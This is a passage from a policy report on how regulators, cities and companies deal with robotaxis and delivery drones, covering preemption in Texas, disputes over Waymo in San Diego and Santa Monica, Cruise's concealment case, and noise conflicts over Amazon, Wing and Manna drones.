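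Many robotaxis can also fail at once, as happened on 31 March 2026 when at least 100 of Baidu's vehicles stopped in traffic in Wuhan, stranding passengers. Wuhan had been one of the Chinese cities most welcoming to the technology. Police blamed a system failure. The national government reportedly stopped granting new permits for automated vehicles. That would have affected Baidu's competitors too, whereas Arizona had acted only against the company involved in a death.

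The number of cars that stopped may explain some of this difference. Regulators can treat one crash as one company's mistake, but a stalled fleet suggests that any company relying on central systems could block a city's roads. China's ministries can also halt permits nationwide, which no American governor can do. Outsiders do not know what Baidu told officials privately, so the Wuhan case is poor evidence about disclosure.

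### Whether concealment does more damage than harm

The next table lists the American cases. "Not alleged" means only that the regulator did not publicly accuse the company of leaving out important facts.

| Case | Worst injury | Repeated fault | Important omission | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Death | No | Not alleged | Suspended its tests |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | None | No | Not alleged | Withdrew its driverless permit |
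| Cruise, August 2023 | Minor | Yes | Not alleged | Persuaded it to halve its fleet |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Serious | No | Yes | Suspended its driverless permits |
| Waymo in Austin, 2025–26 | None | Yes | Not alleged | Asked it to pause at school bus times |
| Waymo in California, 2026 | None | Yes | Not alleged | Barred its driverless cars from freeways |

Cruise's two episodes are the closest before-and-after comparison, because they involved the same company, agency and law and happened only two months apart. The DMV negotiated with Cruise after the first episode but suspended its permits after the second. Cruise's omission could explain the change, but so could the severity of the injury. The October crash also followed a summer of problems, and the DMV may have decided that it had already given Cruise a chance to improve.

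No company in the table combined an important omission with little harm, though such a case would best isolate the effect of concealment. Uber's handling of driver identity fraud in London comes closest, but the fraud put passengers at risk even if none was hurt, and Uber's earlier conduct had already made the regulator wary.

Regulators also find it hard to separate concealment from harm. Suppose a company has reported nine faults and the regulator, believing that it reports 90 per cent of them, estimates that there have been 10. If the regulator then catches the company leaving something out and lowers the assumed reporting rate to 50 per cent, its estimate rises to 18, although the cars are no more dangerous than before. The regulator may then restrict the fleet because it fears unreported harm rather than to punish dishonesty.

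A company's reputation affects how much benefit of the doubt it gets. Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and an official who believes this may see a construction-zone error as a fault in a generally safe system. Cruise had much less goodwill after August 2023. Its executives knew this, which helps explain why they focused on proving that another driver had caused the crash.

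Political timing matters too. Cruise's crash came less than two months after the CPUC had approved its expansion over San Francisco's objections, so state officials had just taken a public risk on the company. Ducey faced re-election in November 2018 and had promoted Arizona as a place with few rules for automated cars. Quickly suspending Uber let him respond to the death without abandoning that policy.

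On this evidence, concealing a harmful event makes things worse for the company, but there is little reason to think that concealment usually does the company more damage than the harm itself. Cruise's fines, the DMV's second ground for suspension and the anger of officials show the added damage from concealment. But a company can lose permission without being accused of concealment, especially after a death or a failed repair, as Uber did in Tempe and Waymo did on California's freeways.

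California's new data could provide a better test of whether concealment affects how regulators respond. Researchers could match companies' reports of stuck cars with fire department and dispatch records, then compare incidents of similar length and severity. If the DMV restricted companies more after incomplete reports than after complete ones, concealment would have an effect separate from severity. Stuck cars would also be numerous enough to compare, unlike crashes that kill or seriously injure someone.

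## What happens when states take power away from cities

Researchers can compare a city before and after a preemption law, as they can before and after a crash. They also need a second city that kept its powers, because relations may be changing everywhere. Suppose a company voluntarily sends 20 incident reports a month to a city that then loses its powers, and 8 a month afterwards, while its reports to the second city fall from 20 to 16. The law would explain 8 of the first city's drop of 12, as long as the two cities would otherwise have changed in the same way.

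Texas took away its cities' power over ride-hailing in 2017, after Austin had regulated Uber and Lyft for more than two years, so ride-hailing in Austin can be compared before and after the change. The state also barred cities from regulating robotaxis that year, before any company sold driverless rides there, so nobody can observe how Austin would have treated robotaxis if it had kept its powers.

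### Austin's fingerprint rule

Austin gave Uber and Lyft temporary permission to operate in October 2014. In December 2015, a new city council voted 9 to 2 to require fingerprint checks for drivers, phased in over about a year. Supporters argued that fingerprints would catch applicants who used someone else's identity. The companies said their name-based checks were good enough, and that fingerprint databases list arrests that never led to a conviction, which could unfairly exclude some Black and Latino drivers. They also had a commercial reason to object, because fingerprinting would slow recruitment.

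Uber and Lyft paid for a petition to replace the rule with a weaker one, and it gathered more than 65,000 signatures. Austin's council put the proposal to voters on 7 May 2016. The companies spent over $8 million on the campaign and won about 39,000 votes, but 56 per cent of voters rejected the proposal. Both companies stopped service in the city two days after the vote.

Uber could have operated under the rule, as it did in Houston, which had required fingerprint checks since 2014. Uber had threatened to leave Houston but stayed, while Lyft left. Houston was a larger market, so leaving it would have cost Uber more. Uber may also have worried that accepting fingerprint checks in a second large Texas city would encourage others to require them.

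Smaller companies moved into Austin and fingerprinted their drivers. One of them, the non-profit RideAustin, published data on more than a million trips. But two of the replacement apps failed on a Saturday night during the South by Southwest festival in March 2017, which helped people who wanted Uber and Lyft back.

A statewide ride-hailing bill failed in the Texas legislature in 2015. A new one passed by large majorities in 2017, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 29 May. It gave a state agency sole power to license ride-hailing companies, required yearly background checks without fingerprints and barred cities from adding their own rules. Airports could still set conditions and charge fees. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day.

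When the state overruled Austin and its voters, the open conflict ended at once, but the city and the companies had not resolved their disagreement about fingerprints. Counting only bans and lawsuits would misleadingly show a great improvement in relations.

The Texas bill failed before the dispute in Austin and passed after it. This also fits the earlier preemption model, in which a company has more reason to fight a city if the fight makes preemption more likely. But about 40 states already had ride-hailing laws when the bill passed, so Texas might have followed them even without the dispute.

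RideAustin, which had volunteered its data, quickly lost riders after Uber and Lyft returned under a state law that stopped the city from regulating them. It closed in 2020, during the pandemic. This is only weak evidence that preemption reduces disclosure, because a local non-profit would probably have shared more than Uber under any law.

### Robotaxis in a city that cannot regulate them

Texas's 2017 automated vehicle law allowed cars to drive without a human if they could obey traffic laws, carried insurance and recorded data. It barred both cities and state agencies from adding rules about how the cars operate, so nobody in Texas issued robotaxi permits.

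In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after the San Francisco crash, but Texas had no permit to suspend. Cruise's driverless cars left Austin's streets only because the company paused its service nationwide two days later.

A second law, passed in 2025, partly filled this gap but gave cities no new powers. Companies that run commercial driverless services now need authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, and had until May 2026 to obtain it. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. Companies must also give emergency crews instructions for dealing with their cars.

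Several Austin-area legislators asked Tesla to delay its robotaxi launch in the city until the new law took effect in September 2025. They could not require a delay because the old law still applied. Tesla launched in June, with employees in the passenger seats.

Austin relies on persuasion too. In 2023 it set up a working group of transport, police, fire and ambulance staff to deal with the companies. The city tells the companies about road closures and large events, passes on complaints and publishes incidents that residents and city workers report. This record gives Austin some evidence of its own, but it leaves out unreported incidents. It also doesn't show how far the cars drove, so a rise in incidents could mean either worse driving or more cars.

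Companies have their own reason to act on a notice about a closed street, since a stuck robotaxi earns nothing. Waymo would have lost rides by staying away from schools at bus times, and it declined the school district's request to do so. These examples suggest that a city without powers can get a company's cooperation more easily when the company would lose little business, although two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

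NACTO, the association of city transport officials, similarly advises all cities to appoint a single contact for robotaxi companies, keep records of every conversation and approach companies before they arrive. Cities collect no robotaxi fees that could pay for new posts, so they mostly fund this work from general funds and pull staff away from other projects. A preempted city may therefore bear more of the cost of cooperation than the company does.

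### Which states have preempted their cities

NACTO describes three common situations. In fully preempted states, such as Texas and Florida, the law explicitly prohibits cities from regulating any part of robotaxi testing or service. In state-led states, such as California, a state permit process overrides local authority. In states where a framework is in progress, such as Washington and Illinois, the state has concerns about robotaxis and will probably create a permit process that leaves cities some authority.

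A table in Buckley and colleagues' study for Washington, DC's transport department covers automated vehicle laws in 35 states and the District of Columbia as of about June 2023. It marks 17 of these 36 jurisdictions as preempting local authority. Comparing the table with NACTO's guide shows how much this count depends on the definition of preemption.

| State | NACTO's description in 2026 | Marked as preempting in the 2023 table |
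|---|---|---|
| Texas | Fully preempted | Yes |
| Florida | Fully preempted | Yes |
| California | State-led | No |
| Illinois | Framework in progress | Yes |
| Washington | Framework in progress | No |
| Arizona | Not one of its examples | No |

A 2017 state law stops Illinois cities from banning automated vehicles, but the state had not decided how it would permit a driverless taxi service.

Arizona's blank entry in the table is more misleading. According to press accounts, cities there cannot block robotaxis, and the state's general traffic code supports this claim. The code applies uniformly across Arizona and bars conflicting local ordinances unless a statute authorises them, so a city could not simply exclude cars that state law allows. The table probably includes only laws that explicitly take away local power over automated vehicles. California's entry is also blank, although San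 Francisco could not stop the expansion it opposed in 2023.

Counting only the states marked as preempting cities therefore understates how many cities lack power over robotaxis. A researcher who used that count to compare relations between companies and cities would treat Phoenix and San Francisco as cities that could regulate robotaxis, and might wrongly conclude that preemption makes no difference.

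Cities can still have power as landowners. Phoenix could not license Waymo's cars, but it owns the airport and could set the terms for admitting them in stages. San Francisco's airport also negotiated phased access with Waymo in 2025, though the city had no say over permits for its streets. Waymo accepted gradual access because it badly wanted to serve both airports and either could refuse it entry. The bargaining may have worked because a pick-up area is small and easy to supervise, so a whole city might not have negotiated as smoothly.

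### San Diego asks for a vote

Waymo announced plans for San Diego in November 2025. By January, the board of the region's transit system, which also oversees taxis, had voted nearly unanimously to oppose the expansion of driverless cars without local regulation, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). The board wanted the state to let communities vote on whether the cars could operate. Times of San Diego (2026) reported that the board also planned to file formal protests with both of California's robotaxi regulators and seek a ban on driverless cars serving the airport.

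Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reported that San Diego's city council unanimously passed a resolution on 14 September 2026 urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate. Before the vote, KOGO's *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reported that the proposed resolution also called for worker protections and endorsed a federal bill on coordination with emergency crews. The council members behind it emphasised the thousands of residents who earn a living as taxi, ride-hailing and delivery drivers.

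Other California cities had already made similar requests. San Francisco passed a resolution in 2024 supporting Senate Bill 915, which would have let local governments regulate automated vehicles, according to a statement by the Teamsters (2024). The bill did not become law. In Los Angeles, the head of the transport department recommended in September 2025 that the council support state and federal bills that prioritized local control (Rubio-Cornejo, 2025, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*).

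Cities that cannot refuse a permit have therefore taken their objections to the state capital, the state's regulators and Congress. This is good evidence that state control moves conflict elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much conflict there would be if cities had the power they want. A council risks little by passing a resolution. If San Diego could license robotaxis, some of the members who voted for local control might approve them, with conditions.

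In San Diego, concern for drivers explains the transit board's objections better than anything Waymo's cars had done in the city. The board objected while Waymo was still planning its launch, and Sean Elo-Rivera, the councillor who led the effort, chaired the board's taxi advisory committee.

Safety became more prominent in November, when the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The next day, Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reported that local transport officials had renewed their call for more control, citing the freeway decision and an incident at a San Diego trolley station. They still wanted their own powers even though the state regulator had just shown that it would act. The restriction may have strengthened their case, because cars that cannot use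 freeways make more of their journeys on city streets.

### Santa Monica's charging lots

Santa Monica cannot decide whether Waymo carries passengers, but it can act against a nuisance on private land. In November 2024 Waymo began charging cars that serve greater Los Angeles at two lots on Broadway run by the charging company Voltera Power. Neighbours complained of reversing beeps, humming, flashing lights, traffic in the alleys and workers talking through the night.

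A year later the city council voted 6 to 0 to declare the lots a public nuisance and order them closed at night. Waymo did not comply and sued the city on 17 December 2025. The city countersued a week later. *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station* (Ferris, 2026) called it the first serious dispute over robotaxi charging.

On 27 July 2026 a judge barred Waymo from using the lots between 11 pm and 6 am until the trial. He found that the city would probably win its nuisance claim and that residents were suffering more than Waymo would, since the company could still offer night rides in cars charged during the day. The order was a significant loss for Waymo, whose cars need charging every day. It removed seven of the lots' 24 working hours, or 29 per cent of their charging time if they were equally busy throughout.

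Both sides had tried to avoid a court fight. City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026) describes months of direct talks, formal requests and extensive mediation. This is one litigant's account, but the judge also accepted that the parties had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic. Casuso's *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (2026) reports the judge's finding that these efforts had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance".

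The residents' relief lasted at most 18 days, because by 14 August the appeal court had temporarily suspended the order, letting the lots operate overnight again. The City of Santa Monica emphasised in *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) that the trial court's findings still stood. Hall's *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026) reports that in September the appeal court extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. Nearly two years after the lots opened, the city had won its main hearing but could not enforce the order.

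Santa Monica's dispute was about lots that kept neighbours awake. A fleet of electric taxis with human drivers could have caused the same problem, and the city says it welcomes automated vehicles. It would probably have objected to the lots even if it had also issued the robotaxi permits. In San Francisco, by contrast, the dispute was over the robotaxis themselves. State law left the supervisors without authority over the cars, and their frustration led them to use their land-use powers to refuse a Waymo car park in 2023.

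The Santa Monica case supports the harm explanation better than San Diego's does, because residents began complaining after the lots opened, about effects they could hear and see. It also weakens the claim that companies defy cities mainly because cities have no power. Santa Monica had a legal remedy, but Waymo still refused to obey the council's order and sued first.

State law may limit even a city's power to influence robotaxis through land use. Hoodline (2026) reported that arguments in the case relied heavily on a California statute intended to reduce local barriers to electric vehicle charging. Legislators did not write that statute to protect robotaxi companies, so a city may find that a law on another subject has already reduced its power over them.

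### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption worry that rules will differ from city to city. A robotaxi can cross several city boundaries in one trip, and Los Angeles County alone contains 88 cities. If each wrote its own rules on equipment, reporting and staffing, a company would have to follow the strictest rules everywhere or change how its cars operate at every boundary. Buckley and colleagues report that several states preempted cities to take a more systematic approach statewide.

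Each additional local veto makes full approval less likely, even when most cities are friendly. Suppose a service needs approval from ten neighbouring cities, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving it. The chance that all ten approve is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The company could leave out a city that refuses, but if that city also bars empty cars from driving through, the service area could split in two.

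Cities may also protect local businesses and workers in ways that hurt riders. Paik and colleagues interpreted bans on Uber under long-serving mayors this way. Taxi owners may have less influence in a state legislature that has to consider riders across many cities. Supporters of preemption can cite San Diego's campaign as a current example, since its leaders openly want to protect drivers' work.

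This argument depends on states being more open to new services than cities, and they are not always. In New York, Governor Hochul's plan for robotaxis outside New York City failed for lack of support among legislators and other groups. A state that holds the power can also keep robotaxis out of a city that wants them.

Expertise is a better reason for states to control some decisions. Few cities can afford engineers who can judge whether driving software is safe, and if 50 cities each tried, they would repeat much of the same work. A state agency can hire specialists and see faults from several cities at once, while cities keep their power over pick-up areas, charging lots and emergency scenes.

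### The case against it

City workers know things that a state agency would struggle to learn, such as which lane a fire crew needs and where a parade will turn. NACTO reports that transport staff who deal with robotaxi companies have found that their most valuable allies are their police and fire departments. Emergency crews can check whether a company's stated procedures work in practice. NACTO also warns that robotaxis interpret road closures differently from human drivers. Waymo's cars, for example, have had trouble with construction zones on California's freeways. NACTO suggests that cities give permit holders fact sheets on how to mark a closure so that the software can process it.

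Cities still have this knowledge under preemption, but they can do less with it. A Texas fire chief who sees the same fault five times can report it to the company or the state, but has to rely on one of them to act. The state may also not understand how urgent a complaint is. For example, a delay that looks short in a statewide report may have come from a vehicle blocking a fire station's only exit.

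Opponents also argue that companies have less reason to cooperate with a city that cannot reward or punish them. The evidence for this is mixed. In Washington, DC, where the council could block the service, Waymo negotiated over a cap and a fee and supported the aim of helping displaced workers. In Austin, where the city had no such power, it declined to pause service near schools. But Santa Monica had some power and still ended up in a lawsuit with the company. A city's demands may matter as much as its power, because a company will resist any request that threatens enough of its business.

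Some proposals would keep state permits but give cities a financial stake in enforcing them. A resolution filed with the Los Angeles City Council (2026) supported California's Senate Bill 1246, which included penalties of up to $10,000, payable to the local government, for each vehicle that obstructs emergency operations. If 20 stalled cars interfered with fire crews during a power cut, the city could receive up to $200,000.

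That would give a city a reason to document obstructions carefully and a company a reason to prevent them. But the city would also have a reason to call minor delays obstructions, so someone else would need to check its claims. The bill would have made checking easier by requiring monthly public reports on stoppages and response times, which both sides could compare with their own records.

### Where the bills in Congress stand

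Congress could take power away from the states, as Texas took it from Austin. The SELF DRIVE Act could override state and local rules that prohibit deployment, but by August it looked unlikely to pass in the current session.

If a bill like this passed, lawyers would probably argue over whether a state restriction on freeway driving counted as prohibiting deployment. California might then have to defend its powers against Congress with the same arguments San Diego now uses against California. Buckley and colleagues warn that broad federal preemption could stop state and local agencies from dealing with practical problems on their roads, but they see a useful federal role in safety standards, cybersecurity and product liability.

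Cities support some federal rules. San Diego endorsed the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill that would require companies to coordinate with emergency crews throughout the country. San Francisco made its own appeal to Congress that July, after traffic jams on Independence Day and malfunctions during a power cut had increased public scrutiny of robotaxis, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). A federal duty to coordinate with emergency crews would protect a city in Texas as much as one in California, and neither would have to persuade its state legislature.

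The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

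## Drone delivery and local objections

Control of land is almost the only power an American city has over a drone delivery company, and it is the same power that gave Santa Monica leverage over Waymo's charging lots. Delivery drones also displace few local workers at first, so they have not faced opposition from organised drivers, as robotaxis have. Several drone companies still met determined opposition, mostly from people near launch sites and flight paths who objected to the noise. This suggests that conflict does not depend mainly on legal power or organised labour.

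### Power over the ground but not the air

The best-known ruling on city drone rules, *Singer v. City of Newton*, comes from a single federal trial judge. Judge Young (2017) struck down rules in Newton, Massachusetts, that required permission to fly over land. He also struck down the city's requirement that owners register every drone with it and its ban on flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA had reserved registration for itself and already had its own rule on keeping drones in sight, with a process for waiving it.

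But Young found that federal law leaves some room for local drone rules, because the FAA had left matters such as zoning and privacy to states and cities. The unchallenged parts of the ordinance survived, including a ban on drone surveillance, and Newton could rewrite the rest. The city appealed and then dropped the case, according to Rupprecht Law, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Young also did not decide how close to the ground federal airspace begins, as Daily Journal pointed out. This matters for deliveries because drones descend over gardens to lower parcels.

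A city can keep a launch site away from houses, but it cannot stop drones launched in the next city from flying overhead. Amazon's newer drone can serve 174 square miles from one site, so one city's zoning decision may affect several others.

A new federal rule could soon bring drones to many more cities. Companies now need separate federal approval in each new location to fly beyond the operator's sight. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule, known as Part 108, that would make such flights routine. Congress gave the agency 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to finish it. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been in White House review since July and had still not appeared on 3 December. Pilots' concerns may explain part of the delay, since some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. If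 federal approval becomes easier to get, the launch site may be the main thing a company still has to negotiate locally.

### Amazon's neighbours in College Station

Amazon began delivering by drone in College Station, Texas, in late 2022. It had permission for 200 flights a day but flew far fewer, since customers ordered only thousands of packages in almost three years, according to FLYING Magazine's *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City*. One resident compared the sound to a giant hive of bees. The city manager's tests measured the noise at between 47 and 61 decibels, Fortune (2024) reported.

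In 2024 Amazon asked the FAA to let it make about 470 flights a day, year-round, with a new drone it expected to be 40 per cent quieter. The city's mayor, Nichols (2024), supported the new drone but asked the FAA to delay the extra flights until Amazon had done more about the noise. He added that so many flights might not fit the site's zoning, which allowed only limited commercial uses compatible with nearby homes. FLYING Magazine later overstated his request, writing that he had urged the FAA to reject the expansion.

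The FAA approved the expansion that September. Its *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) defines extra noise as significant only if it raises the day-night average by at least 1.5 decibels, to 65 decibels or more. This average covers 24 hours and gives extra weight to noise at night. The FAA calculated that the average would reach 65 decibels only within 150 feet of the launch pads, on Amazon's property, and would not exceed 55 decibels at the boundary of any residential property.

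An average like this can be low even where individual flights are loud. For daytime noise of a steady level L, it is

L + 10 × log₁₀(seconds of noise per day ÷ 86,400).

Suppose a drone makes 70 decibels for 30 seconds each time it passes a house, and passes 100 times a day. The daily average is about 55 decibels, and reaching 65 would take roughly 910 passes a day. A resident interrupted 100 times a day and an agency that finds no significant noise can therefore agree on every measurement but disagree about which measure to use, and more data from Amazon would not have settled that disagreement.

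Amazon did more for its neighbours than the FAA had required. It asked the city for homeowners' contact details, met them and then cut its flights, according to UAS Vision's *Noise Complaints Ground Amazon’s Delivery Drones in Texas*. Homeowners told WTAW, a local radio station, that Amazon was willing to promise in writing to limit operations to four an hour and not to renew its lease when it expired in September 2025. Over a 12-hour day, that limit would allow 48 flights, about a tenth of what the FAA had approved. Amazon introduced the quieter drone in November 2024 and said it had received no complaints since. It had also cut the number of flights, so it is unclear which change helped more.

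The service ended in August 2025. City staff had offered to help Amazon find another site, and Nichols wished the company well. The city government and the company cooperated throughout, even though the service angered many residents. A researcher who studied only official relations would have missed most of the conflict.

### Wing's trials in Canberra

Wing, a drone company owned by Alphabet, reported in 2019 that it had made more than 3,000 deliveries during 18 months of trials in three communities in and around Canberra. That is only five or six a day, but it provoked a campaign in the suburb of Bonython, where Wing arrived in July 2018. Bonython Against Drones, a residents' group, collected more than 1,000 signatures and said that about 80 per cent of the residents it canvassed objected. According to Canberra Daily, Wing's chief executive told a public inquiry that 60 per cent of the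 feedback from 119 residents was positive. Neither percentage appears to come from a random sample.

The legislature of the Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, ordered the inquiry in November 2018. The territory's government admitted that it had "very limited" powers over the drones, and the national aviation safety authority acknowledged that no single federal agency was responsible for their noise, The Canberra Times reported. But members of the public told the inquiry that federal officials had misread existing aircraft noise rules. The committee wrote to the federal minister, who conceded that the rules did cover drones, according to ACT Hansard (2019), the legislature's official record. Wing later needed federal noise approval for its service in northern Canberra, as documents from Australia's Department of Infrastructure show.

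A local body with almost no power over drones had thus persuaded a stronger regulator to act, much as Braithwaite recommends weak regulators do. The decisive information was about the law and came from the public, so the company was not the only source of useful evidence.

In March 2019, Wing unveiled quieter propellers that replaced a high-pitched whine with a lower sound, according to *Wing unveils quieter drone for its planned Gungahlin operations* (Bushnell, 2019). The company also ended the Bonython trial and opened a commercial service from a warehouse in Mitchell, in northern Canberra. A new group formed there to oppose the service, and The RiotACT reported that the Bonython campaigners had handed the campaign over to it.

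Wing stopped delivering in Canberra in 2023. It told Australian Aviation that it now launched from shopping centres and had not found a suitable one there. Nelson (2026) reported in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations* that the company had ended all its Australian deliveries by January 2026. The complaints led to changes to the drone and helped bring in federal noise regulation. They probably did not drive the company out, because it stayed for four years after the inquiry.

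### Dublin's councils and the launch sites

Irish councils do not regulate flight either, but they decide whether a drone company may use a site. Manna, an Irish company, began delivering in the Dublin 15 area in February 2024 and was soon making about 150 deliveries a day. The service surprised some residents, including one who learned of it only when she heard a drone over her house, according to Dublin Inquirer's *As delivery drones whirr through the skies of Dublin 15*.

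In 2023, Fingal County Council approved a drone delivery hub at Blanchardstown for three years. But it made Manna dismantle a hub in Clonsilla in 2024 and refused permission for another in Castleknock in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Manna refused permission to retain its Dublin drone delivery hub*. The council refused the Castleknock hub partly because the site was meant for high-tech businesses and a drone hub employs few people. Manna was already flying from Castleknock when it asked for permission, and it did the same at another site, in Coolmine.

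Coolmine averaged 26 flights on Saturdays, its busiest day. The Irish Times' *Strong local opposition to drone delivery company's plans for hub in Dublin* (2025) reported that more than 90 people and groups wrote to the council about the hub, only a handful of them in favour. Yet Manna said it had served about 80,000 people in Dublin 15. Olson's theory would predict this imbalance, because a customer who likes having coffee delivered to the garden loses little if the service ends, while people near the hub hear almost every flight.

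Fingal's council asked for a noise assessment, which Manna commissioned. At their loudest, the drones averaged 66 decibels in transit and 78 during a delivery. In 2024, an aviation official had told councillors to expect about 60 and 65. According to the assessment, the noise of passing drones made an imperceptible or insignificant difference when averaged over 12 hours. Council planners objected that the method assumed the new noise would resemble existing traffic noise and ignored the combined effect of Manna's two hubs. They refused permission on 19 May 2026 (Dublin Inquirer, *Fingal refuses Manna permission to continue flying drones from base in Coolmine*).

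Amazon and Manna both relied on averages. The FAA accepted this approach in Texas, but Fingal's planners did not. Their different duties probably explain much of the difference, because the FAA was applying a national threshold while the council was deciding whether one site suited its neighbourhood.

Manna responded to the refusal by citing an acoustic study from Trinity College Dublin and international noise standards, according to DroneXL's *Manna Points to Trinity Study After Coolmine Refusal* (2026). In June a second council refused it a hub in Dundrum, and three days later Manna suspended all its Irish deliveries. It had completed 300,000 deliveries and said it received one complaint for every 500, according to The Irish Times' *Manna announces ‘strategic pause’ that grounds drone deliveries in Ireland* (2026). That rate implies about 600 complaints, but it doesn't count residents who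 were annoyed and never complained.

Manna blamed the lack of a clear national framework, which left decisions to local planners. The Government of Ireland had published its *National Policy Framework for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) the previous August, but it dealt with high-level strategy. Manna wanted a defined route to expansion, and national rules that provided one could weaken the councils that had refused the company. Robotaxi companies make a similar case for state rather than local control.

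### Christiansburg and Rwanda

Wing had a much better reception in Christiansburg, Virginia, a town of about 22,000 people where it began delivering in October 2019. Virginia Tech researchers mailed a survey to every home twice in November 2020 and advertised it on Facebook. Of the 821 people who gave usable responses, 87 per cent felt positive about drone delivery, compared with no more than 51 per cent in earlier surveys elsewhere (Nelsen, Guthrie and Vinsel, 2021, *When the Drone Is in Your Backyard*). Noise was the most common complaint, but only 17 per cent mentioned it, and three quarters of those people still liked the service.

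There are good reasons to be cautious about the 87 per cent figure. Wing paid for the mailing, promotion and incentives, but was not otherwise involved. Virginia Tech had helped to launch the service. People who liked the drones may have been more likely to reply. Of the 789 people in the comparison of noise complaints, 330 had never seen a delivery drone. About 10 per cent of this group mentioned noise, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen one. Nelsen and colleagues did not report the number of flights, so a resident of Christiansburg may have heard far fewer drones than a resident of Dublin 15.

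The pandemic also helped, as Wing added local businesses and worked with a school librarian to deliver books. In a survey reported in Virginia Tech's *The first U.S. population to experience drone delivery* (2021), 58 per cent of respondents said their opinion of drone delivery had improved. Wing also started in Christiansburg seven months after unveiling its quieter propellers, so the town may have benefited from the earlier complaints in Bonython. Augusta Free Press reported that the service was still busy after two years.

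Rwanda's government hired the American company Zipline to fly blood to hospitals, and flights began in October 2016. Nisingizwe and colleagues counted 12,733 orders delivered by drone between March 2017 and December 2019, about 12 a day (*Effect of unmanned aerial vehicle (drone) delivery on blood product delivery time and wastage in Rwanda*, 2022). Deliveries took 50 minutes on average, 79 minutes less than the estimated drive. Zipline opened a second base in 2018, and in 2022 the government agreed to a large expansion.

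A government that buys the service learns about late deliveries from its own hospitals, and it can decline to renew the contract without banning flights. College Station had neither that information nor a similarly moderate sanction. But a government may also overlook faults in a service it depends on. No residents' campaign like Bonython's became well known in Rwanda, but this is only weak evidence that nobody minded the drones, because the government tolerates little public opposition. People may also accept more noise from drones that deliver blood than from drones that deliver doughnuts.

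| Service | Flight volume | What the company changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, College Station | Thousands of deliveries in almost three years | Cut flights and introduced a quieter drone | Left in August 2025 |
| Wing, Canberra | 5 or 6 deliveries a day during the trials | Fitted quieter propellers and moved its base | Left in 2023 |
| Manna, Dublin 15 | About 150 deliveries a day in 2024 | Dismantled two hubs | Suspended Irish deliveries in June 2026 |
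| Wing, Christiansburg | Not reported in the survey | Added local businesses and library books | Still busy after two years |
| Zipline, Rwanda | About 12 blood orders a day, 2017–2019 | Opened a second base | Government expanded the service |

These cases support the harm explanation better than most of the robotaxi disputes do, because the campaigns began after people heard the drones. But the number of flights does not predict the strength of opposition. A handful of deliveries a day provoked a petition in Canberra, perhaps because of the drone's whine, how close it flew to homes and how little residents thought they gained.

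### The federal pilot programme and willing places

The FAA ran a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020 to test how drones could fit into national airspace, according to its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. State, local and tribal governments applied to lead the projects, with companies as their partners, so officials and companies had to work together before flights began. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Delivery Gets Positive Response in Recent Survey* reported that the Christiansburg service started under this programme. The service's good reception looks like evidence that early engagement helps.

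However, a government that applies to host drones already wants them, and the federal government chose 10 of 149 applicants, presumably favouring those it expected to succeed. Suppose that early meetings make no difference, and that disputes arise in 10 per cent of the 200 towns that are keen on drones and in half of the other 800. A programme that recruited only keen towns would see disputes in 10 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent across all 1,000 towns. Early meetings would appear to work very well even though they had no effect.

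The 139 rejected applicants would make a better comparison group. These governments may have been less well prepared, but they had also wanted drones, so they would have been similarly enthusiastic. Researchers could find out which of them later got a delivery service, when the company first approached officials, and how many residents complained per thousand flights.

Residents may object to drone delivery even when their local government welcomes it. College Station's leaders were proud to host Amazon, but people near the launch site complained. Companies might therefore need to engage early with the people who live closest to the site as well as with officials.

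A successor programme, BEYOND, completed its first phase in 2025. Its second phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). It may therefore produce little evidence about residential streets. Nelsen and colleagues recommended surveying residents before and after drones arrive. Doing this in towns that volunteered and towns that did not would show how much of Christiansburg's goodwill existed before the first delivery.

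## Interviews and disputes about sharing data

People who live near a drone base can hear how often the drones fly, but outsiders know much less about a robotaxi because the company holds the logs. If the information-sharing explanation is right, relations between companies and regulators should improve when companies share more of this data. The evidence comes from interviews with officials and companies about data sharing, and from how both sides acted in past disputes when a city demanded data or a company misled officials.

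### What officials and companies told Washington's researchers

In their study for Washington, DC, Buckley and colleagues interviewed transport staff from Austin, Seattle, San Francisco and Phoenix, agencies in seven states, and five operators between August and October 2024. The operators were Volkswagen, Uber, the automated-delivery company Nuro, and a shuttle company and a robotaxi company that stayed anonymous.

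City staff wanted strong data requirements and a way to check the data's accuracy. State agencies also wanted detailed data, but said they struggled to extract useful information from it. The operators said they complied with federal and state reporting rules, but none would commit to fuller reporting. They also preferred places with fewer reporting requirements, which gives a city that wants robotaxis a reason to require less data.

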